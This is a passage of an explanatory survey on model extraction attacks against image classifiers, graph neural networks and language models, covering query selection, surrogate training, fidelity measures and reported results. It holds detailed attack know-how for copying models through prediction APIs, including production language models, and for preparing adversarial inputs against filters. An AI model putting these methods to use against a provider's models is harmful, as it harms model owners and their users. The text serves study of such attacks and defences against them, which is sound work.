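# Model extraction across images, graphs and text: which attack techniques carry over

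## Model extraction, and how images, graphs and text differ as inputs

Model extraction is the copying of a machine learning model by someone who can send it inputs and see its outputs but has no access to its internals. Companies often keep their models on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software submit an input and receive a prediction. The weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, stay with the company. Each prediction still reveals a little about the model, and someone who collects enough of them can train a second model that behaves much like the first. Researchers call the original the victim model and the copy the surrogate. Many papers also use "target" or "teacher" for the original, "substitute" or "student" for the copy, and "model stealing" for extraction.

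*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, gave model extraction its present form. It describes an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the weights or training data and tries to learn a function that matches the victim model on nearly all inputs of interest. Learning theorists had long studied the related question of how many queries it takes to learn an unknown function when each query returns only a class label. In 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers train models on their own data, and these models returned precise confidence values along with the class. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other users for predictions. Tramèr and colleagues mostly attacked simple models, such as logistic regressions and decision trees. Later researchers worked out the standard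 techniques on image classifiers.

### Why anyone copies a model

One motive for extracting a model is to save money. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, cite a 340-million-parameter model that cost 61,000 dollars in hardware to train once, a small sum by 2026 standards. They add that searching for a good architecture and training settings often costs more than the final run, and the owner also has to collect and label the data. An attacker avoids most of this expense because the victim's model labels the data. In 2016 Google's minimum price was 0.50 dollars per thousand queries, so 100,000 labels would have cost 50 dollars. A service that recovers its training costs through query charges loses money once a customer can build a copy for less than those charges.

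The other motive is to prepare for a further attack. With a local copy, the attacker can see every weight and run as many trials as they like without the service detecting them. They can search the copy for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, and then try these on the victim. If the victim is a spam or fraud filter, the copy helps the attacker find messages that pass. A copy can also help with membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data. The two motives require different kinds of copy, and Jagielski and colleagues call the money motive theft and the preparatory one reconnaissance.

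### The loop and its training loss

Most extraction attacks follow the same four stages. The attacker obtains or constructs inputs, sends them to the victim and records the answers, trains a surrogate on the resulting pairs, and evaluates the surrogate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe these stages for language models in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, and the same stages apply equally well to images and graphs. In practice, prices and rate limits set the query budget $B$, the number of inputs the attacker can send. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 queries by default and also test budgets of 100 and 10,000.

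Let $f_V$ be the victim and $f_S(\cdot\,;\theta)$ the surrogate with weights $\theta$. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_B$ the attacker records the answers $r_i = f_V(x_i)$ and then looks for the weights that bring the surrogate's answers as close as possible to the recorded ones:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell\big(r_i,\,f_S(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

For a classifier with $K$ classes the usual loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy,

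$$\ell(r,p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\log p_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $p_k$ the surrogate's. Suppose the victim's answer to an image is 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", while the surrogate's is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.89. It reaches its minimum, about 0.80, when the surrogate gives exactly the victim's three numbers. An answer with a probability for every class is a soft label. If the service returns only the word "cat", a hard label, then $r$ is 1 for "cat" and 0 elsewhere, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69, and training pushes the surrogate towards full certainty whatever doubts the victim had.

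The procedure is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Owners also distill their own models to make smaller ones. Before training, distillation often involves raising each of the victim's probabilities to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is called the temperature, and rescaling them to sum to 1. With $T=2$, the answer above becomes roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which gives more weight to the less likely classes.

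Attackers differ in how many times they repeat the loop of querying and training. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker with a stock of real images as usually sending all of them and then training once. An attacker who has to invent inputs alternates between querying and training, so that each round of inputs can build on the last. In both cases the number of queries is limited, so the choice of inputs matters. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as finding the set of at most $B$ inputs that yields the most information about the victim. A smaller family of attacks, including the one in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), computes the victim's weights from its outputs without the training loop.

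### Accuracy and fidelity

The true labels appear nowhere in the loss. The surrogate learns from the victim's answers, mistakes included, so there are two ways to grade it. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share on which surrogate and victim give the same answer, right or wrong. For test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with true classes $y_i$, and with $\hat y_S$ and $\hat y_V$ for the most likely class according to surrogate and victim,

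$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[\hat y_S(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[\hat y_S(x_i)=\hat y_V(x_i)].$$

Accuracy and fidelity can differ widely. Suppose that on 100 test inputs the victim is right 80 times and the surrogate 78 times. Fidelity is highest if the surrogate repeats the victim's wrong answer on all 20 inputs that the victim gets wrong. The models then differ on only two inputs, and fidelity is 98%. Fidelity is lowest if the models never err on the same input. The surrogate is then right on all 20 of the victim's errors and wrong on 22 inputs that the victim gets right, so the models agree on the remaining 58 and fidelity is 58%. In general, for accuracies $a_V$ and $a_S$ that sum to more than 1, fidelity can range from $a_V+a_S-1$ to $1-|a_V-a_S|$. Matching the victim's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate makes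 the victim's mistakes.

A thief wants an accurate copy and would welcome one that corrects the victim's errors. An attacker doing reconnaissance needs the copy to reproduce those errors, because an adversarial example found on the copy is useful only if it also fools the original. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the difference with three lines through a cloud of points in two colours. The victim's line puts four points on the wrong side. A second line, at a slightly different angle, misclassifies the same four points, so it has perfect fidelity on the points shown. A third line separates the colours without error, so it is more accurate than the second but less faithful to the victim.

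Jagielski and colleagues rank these goals by difficulty. Accuracy is the easiest, followed by fidelity, which is always relative to some distribution of inputs. A surrogate can agree with the victim on ordinary photographs but disagree on altered ones. Functional equivalence is the hardest of these goals, since it requires the two models to agree on every possible input. Recovering the exact weights would go further still, but the victim's answers can't determine them for the usual networks, because different weights can produce identical answers. For example, many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In such a network, doubling a unit's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged.

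High fidelity also doesn't fully determine how a surrogate behaves. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) points out that answers to a finite set of queries constrain the surrogate only at those inputs, and many different surrogates fit them about equally well. Two surrogates that each agree with the victim on 90 of 100 inputs can disagree with each other on as many as 20.

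The vocabulary has changed since 2016, which can mislead readers of older papers. Tramèr and colleagues used "extraction accuracy" to mean one minus the average disagreement between victim and copy over a test set, which later definitions call fidelity. They also measured disagreement on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, which is a stricter test because most such inputs look nothing like real data.

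### An image classifier

An image classifier is a function from a fixed number of pixel values to a fixed number of class probabilities. In the standard ImageNet format, a picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all, and the classifier maps them to 1,000 probabilities. Its last layer computes one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities by

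$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j}} .$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. The prediction depends only on the photograph and the model, so an attacker who sends the same photograph twice gets the same answer, regardless of what they send in between, as long as the owner has not changed the model.

### A graph neural network

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In a social network, the nodes may be users, the edges friendships, and a node's features the entries in that user's profile. A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions from both the features and the edges. Most extraction research on GNNs concerns node classification, where the model predicts a class for each node, such as the topic of a paper in a citation network.

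GNNs work by message passing. In each layer, every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own. One common rule takes the mean, as Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, explain for a network called GraphSAGE. With a matrix of learned weights $W^{(l)}$ and a ReLU, one step reads

$$h_v^{(l)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W^{(l)}\;\frac{h_v^{(l-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(l-1)}}{1+|N(v)|}\right),$$

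where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$ and $h_v^{(0)}$ is the vector of its features. Take a node with the single feature 4 and two neighbours that both have the feature 1, and set the weight to 1. After one step the node's value is $(4+1+1)/3=2$. Remove one of the edges and it becomes 2.5; link the node to a third neighbour with the feature 10 and it becomes 4. The node's own feature never changed.

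A second layer repeats the step on the new values, which already contain information from the neighbours' neighbours. A GNN with $l$ layers therefore draws on everything within $l$ edges of the node. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, use a two-layer graph convolutional network and write it for all nodes at once:

$$f(A,X)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

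Here $X$ holds the features, $A$ records which nodes share an edge, and $\hat A$ is a version of $A$ that links each node to itself and scales every edge by the number of links at its two ends. Each multiplication by $\hat A$ is one round of message passing. Training sets only the matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$, but Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate performs like the victim, even if its weights or architecture differ.

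GNNs can be transductive or inductive. A transductive GNN learns on a single fixed graph and predicts classes for the unlabelled nodes of that graph, so the owner has to retrain it if new nodes arrive. An inductive GNN learns aggregation rules that also apply to nodes and whole graphs that were not in its training data. The setting determines what an attacker can submit as a query. An attacker querying an inductive model submits a node together with its surroundings, and can use their own graph. *CITED* (2026) formalises the transductive setting so that every node and edge of the query graph already belongs to the victim's training graph.

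Research on graph extraction began mostly with transductive models, according to *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025). Shen and colleagues call that setting unrealistic because an outsider takes no part in the victim's training. *CITED* defends it as the natural case for citation networks, social networks and recommendation systems. Whether the setting is realistic depends largely on who supplies the graph. A platform that classifies its own users has one graph, and an attacker can join it by opening accounts. Wu and colleagues give the example of a credit network in which the attacker knows the profiles and transactions of the accounts they created. If the platform later retrains on its current users, those accounts become part of the training graph, even though the attacker has no access to the training process. A vendor that classifies graphs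 for many different customers needs an inductive model, and in that case Shen and colleagues' objection holds.

### A language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The vocabulary of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has 32,000 tokens, and that of GPT-4 about 100,000, by the count in Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Given a prompt $p$, the network computes an internal vector $g(p)$, the hidden state, and a final matrix $W$ turns this vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then gives the probabilities for the next token:

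$$f(p)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,g(p)\big).$$

Up to this point the model is a classifier with a very large number of classes. It differs from other classifiers in decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and only three tokens are possible: "Paris" with logit 5, "Lyon" with logit 3 and "a" with logit 1. The probabilities are then about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would choose "Lyon" in about 12% of runs. The system appends the chosen token to the prompt, runs the network again, and repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end.

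The customer often receives only the finished text. Liu and colleagues assume this in their benchmark, so the attacker sees no token probabilities or hidden states. The surrogate in such an attack is usually a smaller language model that learns to reproduce the victim's text token by token.

### What the image techniques rely on

The original extraction techniques exploit three properties of image classifiers: the classifier handles each input separately, an attacker can change an input in small, practically continuous steps, and the output is a short vector of fixed length. Graphs and text each lack at least one of these properties.

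| Property | Image classifier | GNN that classifies nodes | Language model that generates text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input stands alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inputs change in small continuous steps | Yes | Features sometimes, edges never | No |
| Answer is a short vector of fixed length | Yes | Yes | No |

Because an image classifier handles each picture on its own, an attacker can send any set of pictures in any order and treat each answer as a separate training example. The same works for prompts. The words in a prompt affect one another, but the attacker wrote all of them and can store the whole prompt with its answer. With nodes in a graph, the answer also depends on neighbours whose features the attacker may not know, so a record of the node's own features and the answer leaves out part of the input. For this reason, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier strategies do not apply directly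 to GNNs. In their example, friendships on a social network are public but users' interests are private, so the attacker sees the edges without the features. In other cases the attacker sees the features without the edges. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes reconstructing the graph's structure as part of GNN extraction, but this applies only to attackers who don't already have the edges. These difficulties arise when a GNN makes predictions about nodes. A GNN that classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, handles each graph separately, much as an image classifier handles each picture.

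An attacker can change an image slightly and see how the victim's output responds. If raising one pixel value increases the probability of "cat", the attacker learns in which direction the answer moves, and can use this to find inputs near the boundary between two classes or to steer a program that generates queries. A stored image has only 256 levels per colour value, but these are fine enough for the purpose. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because the numbers that identify tokens in the vocabulary are arbitrary labels. There is no token halfway between "not" and "very", and swapping one for the other in "the film was not good" reverses the meaning. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason why attacks that estimate slopes from small input changes do not carry over to production language models. In graphs, some node features are continuous measurements that an attacker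 can change slightly, but an edge is either present or absent. Adding a single edge can also affect many nodes. In a two-layer GNN with mean aggregation, it can change the answers for the nodes at both its ends and for all their direct neighbours.

The fixed answer vector keeps the cross-entropy loss and the definition of fidelity simple. Node classification also has one, usually with far fewer classes than ImageNet. Generated text varies in length, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. Testing for identical answers then means little, because a victim that samples its tokens would often give a different answer on a second run. Researchers therefore have to replace label agreement with other measures. Liu and colleagues score a surrogate's capability on held-out tasks and measure its similarity to the victim separately. Zhao, Gong and Li (2025), in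 *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, propose specialised metrics for generative models. Text models that only classify avoid the problem. A sentiment classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative returns two probabilities, and of the three properties it lacks only the small continuous steps.

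## Choosing queries from real images, sentences and nodes

The owner of a victim model usually keeps its training data private, so an attacker has to find other inputs to send. Attackers can download millions of photographs and sentences from public collections, and the victim's outputs serve as labels. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) tests how well an attacker can copy a model using public photographs. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or training data, or even what its classes mean, and most of the photographs are unrelated to the victim's task.

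### Knockoff Nets

Orekondy and colleagues trained four victim models, all ResNet-34s, a common image network with 34 layers. One sorted pictures into 256 kinds of object, one recognised 200 bird species, one recognised 67 types of indoor scene, and one graded retinal photographs on a five-step scale of diabetic eye disease.

The attacker first chooses a pool of images. The main pool was the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, which cover 1,000 categories. These include 42% of the object victim's classes but only 1% of the bird species and none of the retina grades. The attacker then draws 60,000 photographs at random, sends them to the victim, stores the full vector of probabilities for each, and trains a surrogate on these pairs with the cross-entropy loss. Like the victims, the surrogate was a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet.

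With random photographs from ImageNet as queries, the surrogates reached between 0.82 and 0.96 of their victims' accuracy. The copy of the bird classifier correctly classified 68.0% of test pictures, against 76.5% for the victim, although it had seen almost none of those species during the attack. Soft labels are a plausible explanation. Even for a photograph of a dog, the victim still divides its probability among 200 bird species, in proportions that depend on the colours, shapes and textures it has learned to detect. Each answer therefore gives the attacker 200 numbers that carry information about those learned features.

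Random choice wastes queries on pictures that reveal little, so Orekondy and colleagues also tried an adaptive rule that learns which categories of photograph are worth sending. It needs extra information: every image in the pool must carry a category label, such as the ImageNet category it belongs to. These labels need not correspond to the victim's classes. The rule keeps a preference $H_t(z)$ for each category $z$ and turns the preferences into probabilities $\pi_t(z)$ with a softmax. It draws a category $z_t$, sends photographs from it, computes a reward $r_t$ from the answers and updates the preference:

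$$H_{t+1}(z_t)=H_t(z_t)+\alpha\,(r_t-\bar r_t)\,\big(1-\pi_t(z_t)\big),$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average of recent rewards and $\alpha$ the step size. A category that earns more than the recent average becomes more likely to come up again. In practice the categories form a tree, and the rule first picks a broad group and then a category within it.

Orekondy and colleagues tried three rewards. The certainty reward is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, so probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.5. A large gap suggests that the picture resembles the victim's training data. The diversity reward discourages sending the same kind of picture repeatedly, and the loss reward favours pictures for which the surrogate's output still differs from the victim's.

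The table gives test accuracy in per cent after 60,000 queries. The mixed pool contained 2.2 million images, including the training images of all four victims.

| Victim | Victim's own accuracy | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, adaptive | Mixed pool, random | Mixed pool, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78.8 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 82.7 |
| Birds | 76.5 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 74.7 |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 76.3 |
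| Retinas | 58.1 | 47.7 | 44.6 | 48.9 | 48.3 |

Adaptive choice helps most when the attacker has to find the victim's own training images in a larger pool. With the mixed pool, the rule needed about 10,000 queries to copy the bird classifier as well as random choice did with 60,000. The gains are small with unrelated photographs. Orekondy and colleagues report that the retina surrogate lost 3.1 points with ImageNet, although they call the improvement consistent. They found that the retina victim gave confident answers to every image, so the rule had almost nothing to learn from.

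Orekondy and colleagues also attacked a commercial service that reports facial characteristics. They spent about 30 dollars, enough for 15,000 to 30,000 answers at the one to two dollars per thousand queries that such services charged. The surrogates, trained on the service's answers to randomly chosen face photographs, reached 0.76 to 0.82 of its accuracy. This attack was easier than the others in one respect, because the attackers knew what the classes meant and used only relevant images. The service returned nothing for a picture without a face, so the pool consisted of face photographs.

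### What makes a good pool

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) reran Knockoff Nets as a baseline for its own attack, which uses synthetic queries. The Knockoff Nets attack sent each victim all the training images of one borrowed dataset. With CIFAR-10, small pictures of animals and vehicles, the copy reached 0.97 of the victim's accuracy on house numbers and 0.92 on traffic signs. CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes, gave 0.89 against a CIFAR-10 classifier. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave 0.52 against a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing. An earlier passage in the paper gives this last figure as 0.41, but the results table lists 0.41 for an attack that uses random noise.

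Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the pool resembles the victim's data. This explanation fits the results for digits and clothes, but not the best result, which came from using images of animals and vehicles to copy a house-number classifier. That classifier was easy to copy in general, since random noise alone recovered 0.82 of its accuracy.

Variety explains more of the evidence. MNIST images all show light strokes on a dark background, while CIFAR-10 images vary in colour, texture and shape. When Orekondy and colleagues replaced ImageNet with OpenImages, another large and mixed collection, the share of the victim's accuracy that the surrogate reached changed by at most 0.04. Atli and colleagues tested a pool with little variety, using retina photographs to attack four classifiers of other subjects. The surrogates' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%.

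An attacker can also make up for poorly matched data with more queries. Copycat CNN (Correia-Silva et al., 2018) reached 94.0% accuracy against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3.4 million queries from unrelated images, and 90.0% with 269,000 queries from related images. These results don't show that unrelated images are better, because, as *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) points out, the two attacks had very different query budgets.

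### Doubts about realistic victims

Atli and colleagues first confirmed the original results. With 100,000 ImageNet photographs, their surrogates recovered 0.97 of the object classifier's accuracy and 0.91 of the bird classifier's, but only 0.75 of the retina classifier's. They then varied the attack's conditions to see which ones it depended on.

In the original experiments, the victim and surrogate both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which also supplied the queries. For their first change, Atli and colleagues trained two smaller victims from scratch, a five-layer network for traffic signs and a nine-layer one for CIFAR-10. The surrogates reached only 0.59 to 0.61 of the first victim's accuracy and 0.73 to 0.76 of the second's, compared with 0.87 to 0.97 for pretrained victims on the same two tasks.

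Next they had the victim return hard labels. The surrogate of the bird classifier fell from 54.8% accuracy to 18.0%, and that of the object classifier from 68.5% to 41.9%. The traffic sign surrogate lost less than one point. Atli and colleagues relate the drop to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more when there are 200 alternatives. This fits the bird classifier, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and its surrogate still fell from 71.1% to 53.6%. Another cause may be that the victim assigns few random photographs to some classes. In an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the victim labeled few ImageNet pictures "deer" or "horse", and the surrogate was 11 and 17 points less accurate than the victim on those classes.

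Unrelated photographs are also easy to spot. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to separate them from ordinary customers' images, and it caught at least 90% of them for four of the five victim models. They were still pessimistic about owners' prospects, because an attacker who knows what the victim model is for can collect the right kind of pictures from search engines or data vendors, which makes the attack stronger and nearly impossible to distinguish from normal use.

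Oliynyk and colleagues tested this stronger attacker on three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only hard labels. The attacker used the victim's own training images, images from CINIC-10 (another dataset with the same ten classes), or pictures from an image generator. The percentages below show the fidelity of a ResNet-18 surrogate to a ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch.

| Queries | Victim's training images | CINIC-10 | Generated pictures |
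|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| 10,000 | 91.0 | 84.7 | 73.4 |
| 45,000 | 93.4 | 89.6 | 77.3 |

Training the victim from scratch gave its owner little protection. With 45,000 CINIC-10 images, fidelity was 91.8% against a pretrained ResNet-34 and 89.6% against the one trained from scratch. If the surrogate also started from scratch, it copied the pretrained victim slightly less well than the other two victims. These results don't directly contradict Atli and colleagues, who used unrelated photographs, but they show that the weakness disappears once the attacker has relevant ones. Kariyappa and colleagues' surrogates began with random weights, which also counts against the idea that Knockoff Nets depends on a shared pretrained start.

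Better images help the attacker copy the victim's mistakes less than its correct answers. Oliynyk and colleagues used the ResNet-34 trained from scratch as the victim, and gave a surrogate the same architecture and 45,000 of the victim's training images. The surrogate matched the victim's answer on 98% of the test images that the victim classified correctly, but on only 21% of those it got wrong. It was also more accurate than the victim, at 96.7% against 93.6%. Such a copy is more useful to an attacker who wants to steal the model's capabilities than to one who wants to study the victim before attacking it further.

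Percentages from different papers are hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, found that only a small fraction of them are comparable, because they assume different attacker knowledge and report different measures. Knockoff Nets is still used as a standard attack. Baltz and colleagues ran it in 2026 with adaptive choice, but they took the pool from the same dataset as the victim's training data, not from the unrelated photographs that made the attack surprising in 2018.

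### Active learning on images and text

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed to train a model. It was developed for settings where human experts label the data, but in extraction the victim model supplies the labels. The attacker queries the victim on a small random sample from the pool, trains an interim surrogate on the answers and uses it to score the remaining items. The attacker then queries the highest-scoring items, retrains the surrogate and repeats until the query budget runs out.

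A common score is the entropy of the interim surrogate's probabilities,

$$E(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)\log p_k(x),$$

which is high when the surrogate is unsure. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of about 1.03, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 one of about 0.11. The first item probably lies near a boundary between classes, where the victim's answer would teach the surrogate more.

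In Knockoff Nets, Orekondy and colleagues found that rewarding uncertainty worked worse than rewarding certainty, which seems to conflict with this result. But they measured the victim's uncertainty, which is often high for irrelevant pictures in a pool of mostly unrelated photographs. Active learning uses the surrogate's entropy to measure what the surrogate has yet to learn. That entropy can also be high for irrelevant pictures, which is one reason to combine it with other criteria or to start from a pool of relevant pictures.

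The procedure carries over to text with little change. The attacker picks whole sentences from a collection, so there is no need to alter an input in small steps, and the entropy formula applies to any classifier that returns probabilities. The formula needs only the unlabelled pool and the surrogate's output, not the category labels that the adaptive rule in Knockoff Nets uses. Yi and colleagues had already used active learning to copy a shallow text classifier in 2018, but according to *ALDEN* (2026) their attack needed some data from the victim's own domain.

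*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) replaced such data with unlabelled public data and reports high fidelity after querying 10 to 30% of the pool. ActiveThief (Pal and colleagues, 2020) also combines public data with active learning and, according to *ALDEN*, extracted both image and text classifiers. A small share of a large pool can still require many queries. For example, 10% of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs is 120,000 queries.

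For text, the attack in *MeaeQ* (2023) matched or exceeded the accuracy of the methods it was compared with, using about half as many queries. The four victims classified film reviews by sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB), news articles by topic (AG News) and posts as hate speech or not. In the best case for each dataset, the surrogate had 92.8% of the victim's accuracy on SST-2, 86.1% on IMDB, 91.1% on AG News and 88.8% on hate speech. Attackers have also copied text classifiers using random sequences of words instead of real sentences. All of these victims return one class from a short list, so the results don't show how to choose prompts for a model that writes text.

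The benefit of active learning depends on the query budget. Oliynyk and colleagues tested an earlier selection method on their pool of 45,000 generated images. With 10,000 queries, it raised fidelity over random choice by 3.3 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the victim. With 20,000, the gain was 1.2 to 4.5 points. With 1,000 or 5,000, it sometimes did worse than random choice, by up to 2.2 points, probably because an interim surrogate trained on so few answers is a poor guide to which images are informative. At 45,000, the attacker sends the whole pool, so there is nothing to select. Changing the pool had a larger effect than active learning. With 10,000 randomly chosen queries, switching from generated images to CINIC-10 raised fidelity by 10 to 16 points.

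### Choosing nodes in a graph

In a graph, a node's position affects how useful it is to query. Message passing makes nearby nodes partly redundant as queries, because their answers draw on much of the same information. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *CEGA* that earlier attacks on node classifiers did not account for realistic limits on the number of queries and the size of each batch, while budget-saving methods from other fields did not account for the links between nodes. Large batches cost money and may alert the provider, so their attack, CEGA, starts with a few randomly chosen nodes and adds a small batch in each round.

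CEGA ranks each candidate by three criteria and combines the rankings. Its measure of how central a node is comes from PageRank, a method originally developed to rank web pages. For a graph of $N$ nodes, the score of node $v$ is

$$R(v)=\frac{1-\xi}{N}+\xi\sum_{w\in \mathrm{in}(v)}\frac{R(w)}{L(w)},$$

where $\mathrm{in}(v)$ is the set of nodes with an edge to $v$, $L(w)$ is the number of edges leaving $w$, and $\xi$ is usually 0.85. Each node passes its score on in equal parts along its edges, so a node ranks high if many nodes link to it, especially high-scoring ones. Take one node linked in both directions to three others that have no further links. The formula gives the central node about 0.48 and each of the others about 0.17, so CEGA would favour the centre.

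The uncertainty criterion is the entropy of the interim surrogate's prediction, as with images and text. Wang and colleagues also describe an alternative that takes more computation, which adds small random changes to the nodes' features and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. The attacker runs this test on the surrogate, so it uses no queries, but it requires features that can vary continuously.

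The third criterion is diversity. The interim surrogate represents each node as a vector, called an embedding. CEGA groups the embeddings of the nodes it has already queried into as many clusters as there are classes. It then assigns each candidate to the nearest cluster and checks whether earlier queries already cover that cluster too heavily. Without this step, the attack could use a whole batch on one well-connected and confusing part of the graph.

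On six graphs, CEGA's surrogates were 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate than surrogates trained on randomly chosen nodes, although a later benchmark found the method unstable. Oliynyk and colleagues measured a gain of roughly the same size on images, but CEGA requires more information before the attacker can choose queries. The attacker needs the features of all candidate nodes and the edges between them, because PageRank runs over the whole candidate graph and the interim GNN uses each node's neighbours to make a prediction. This graph can be separate from the one the owner used to train the victim.

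A pool of photographs or sentences has no edges, so PageRank has no direct counterpart there. An attacker could measure how close each picture is to the others, but would have to choose which features to compare and then compute the distances. A graph comes with edges, but an attacker who sees only the accounts they opened and those accounts' direct contacts can't compute CEGA's ranking for the rest of the network.

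## How neighbours change the attack on graph models

Besides affecting the choice of queries, missing edges spoil the surrogate's training data, because the victim's output for a node depends on its neighbours' features as well as its own. Suppose each node has a single feature between 0 and 1. The victim averages a node's feature with those of its neighbours and outputs "high" if the mean is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise. One node has the feature 0.2, and its two neighbours have 0.9 and 0.8. The mean is $(0.2+0.9+0.8)/3$, about 0.63, so the victim outputs "high". If the node had no neighbours, the mean would be 0.2 and the output "low".

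An attacker who follows the image recipe stores the feature 0.2 with the answer "high". A second node also has the feature 0.2, but its neighbours have 0.1 and 0.3, so the mean is 0.2 and the attacker stores 0.2 with "low". A surrogate that sees only a node's own feature must give both nodes the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Further queries don't help, since they only add more contradictory pairs. An attacker who also records the neighbours' features avoids these contradictions and can learn the threshold.

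Real nodes usually have hundreds of features, so exact contradictions are rare. But a surrogate without edges still has to estimate the neighbours' contribution from the node's own features, and the estimate is often wrong.

### Filling in missing features and edges

Wu and colleagues measured this effect on three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, in which each node is a publication and each edge a citation. The victim models returned hard labels. Three kinds of knowledge could help the attacker: the features of the nodes they query, the edges, and a shadow graph, which is a separate graph from the same domain with its own features, edges and labels. Wu and colleagues define seven attacks, one for each combination of at least one of these, and leave the attacker with none of them as an open problem.

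The table gives the surrogates' fidelity in per cent.

| Attack | What the attacker has | How the attack fills the gap | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Features | Ignores edges | 59.0 | 63.2 | 76.1 |
| Attack-0 | Features, nearby edges | Estimates the neighbours' features | 89.6 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| Attack-1 | Features | Learns edges from the features | 82.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
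| Attack-2 | All edges | Uses an identifier as each node's features | 80.9 | 60.2 | 72.8 |
| Attack-3 | Shadow graph | Trains on the shadow graph | 79.0 | 71.4 | 81.8 |
| Attack-4 | Shadow graph, features, nearby edges | Trains on the shadow graph and Attack-0's graph | 79.0 | 73.6 | 83.7 |
| Attack-5 | Shadow graph, features | Trains on the shadow graph and Attack-1's graph | 80.7 | 72.7 | 81.8 |
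| Attack-6 | Shadow graph, all edges | Combines the outputs of two surrogates | 79.1 | 73.1 | 81.3 |

The baseline is an ordinary neural network that predicts a node's class from that node's features alone, without any real or learned edges. The gap between it and Attack-0 is 31 percentage points on Cora, 22 on Citeseer and 13 on Pubmed.

In Attack-0 the attacker queries about 25% of the nodes, knows their features and sees all edges within two steps of them. The features of the surrounding nodes are missing, so the attack estimates them from queried nodes nearby. For a node with $n$ queried neighbours and $m$ queried nodes two steps away, the estimate is

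$$\tilde x=\alpha\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{x_j}{D_j}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{x_k}{D_k},$$

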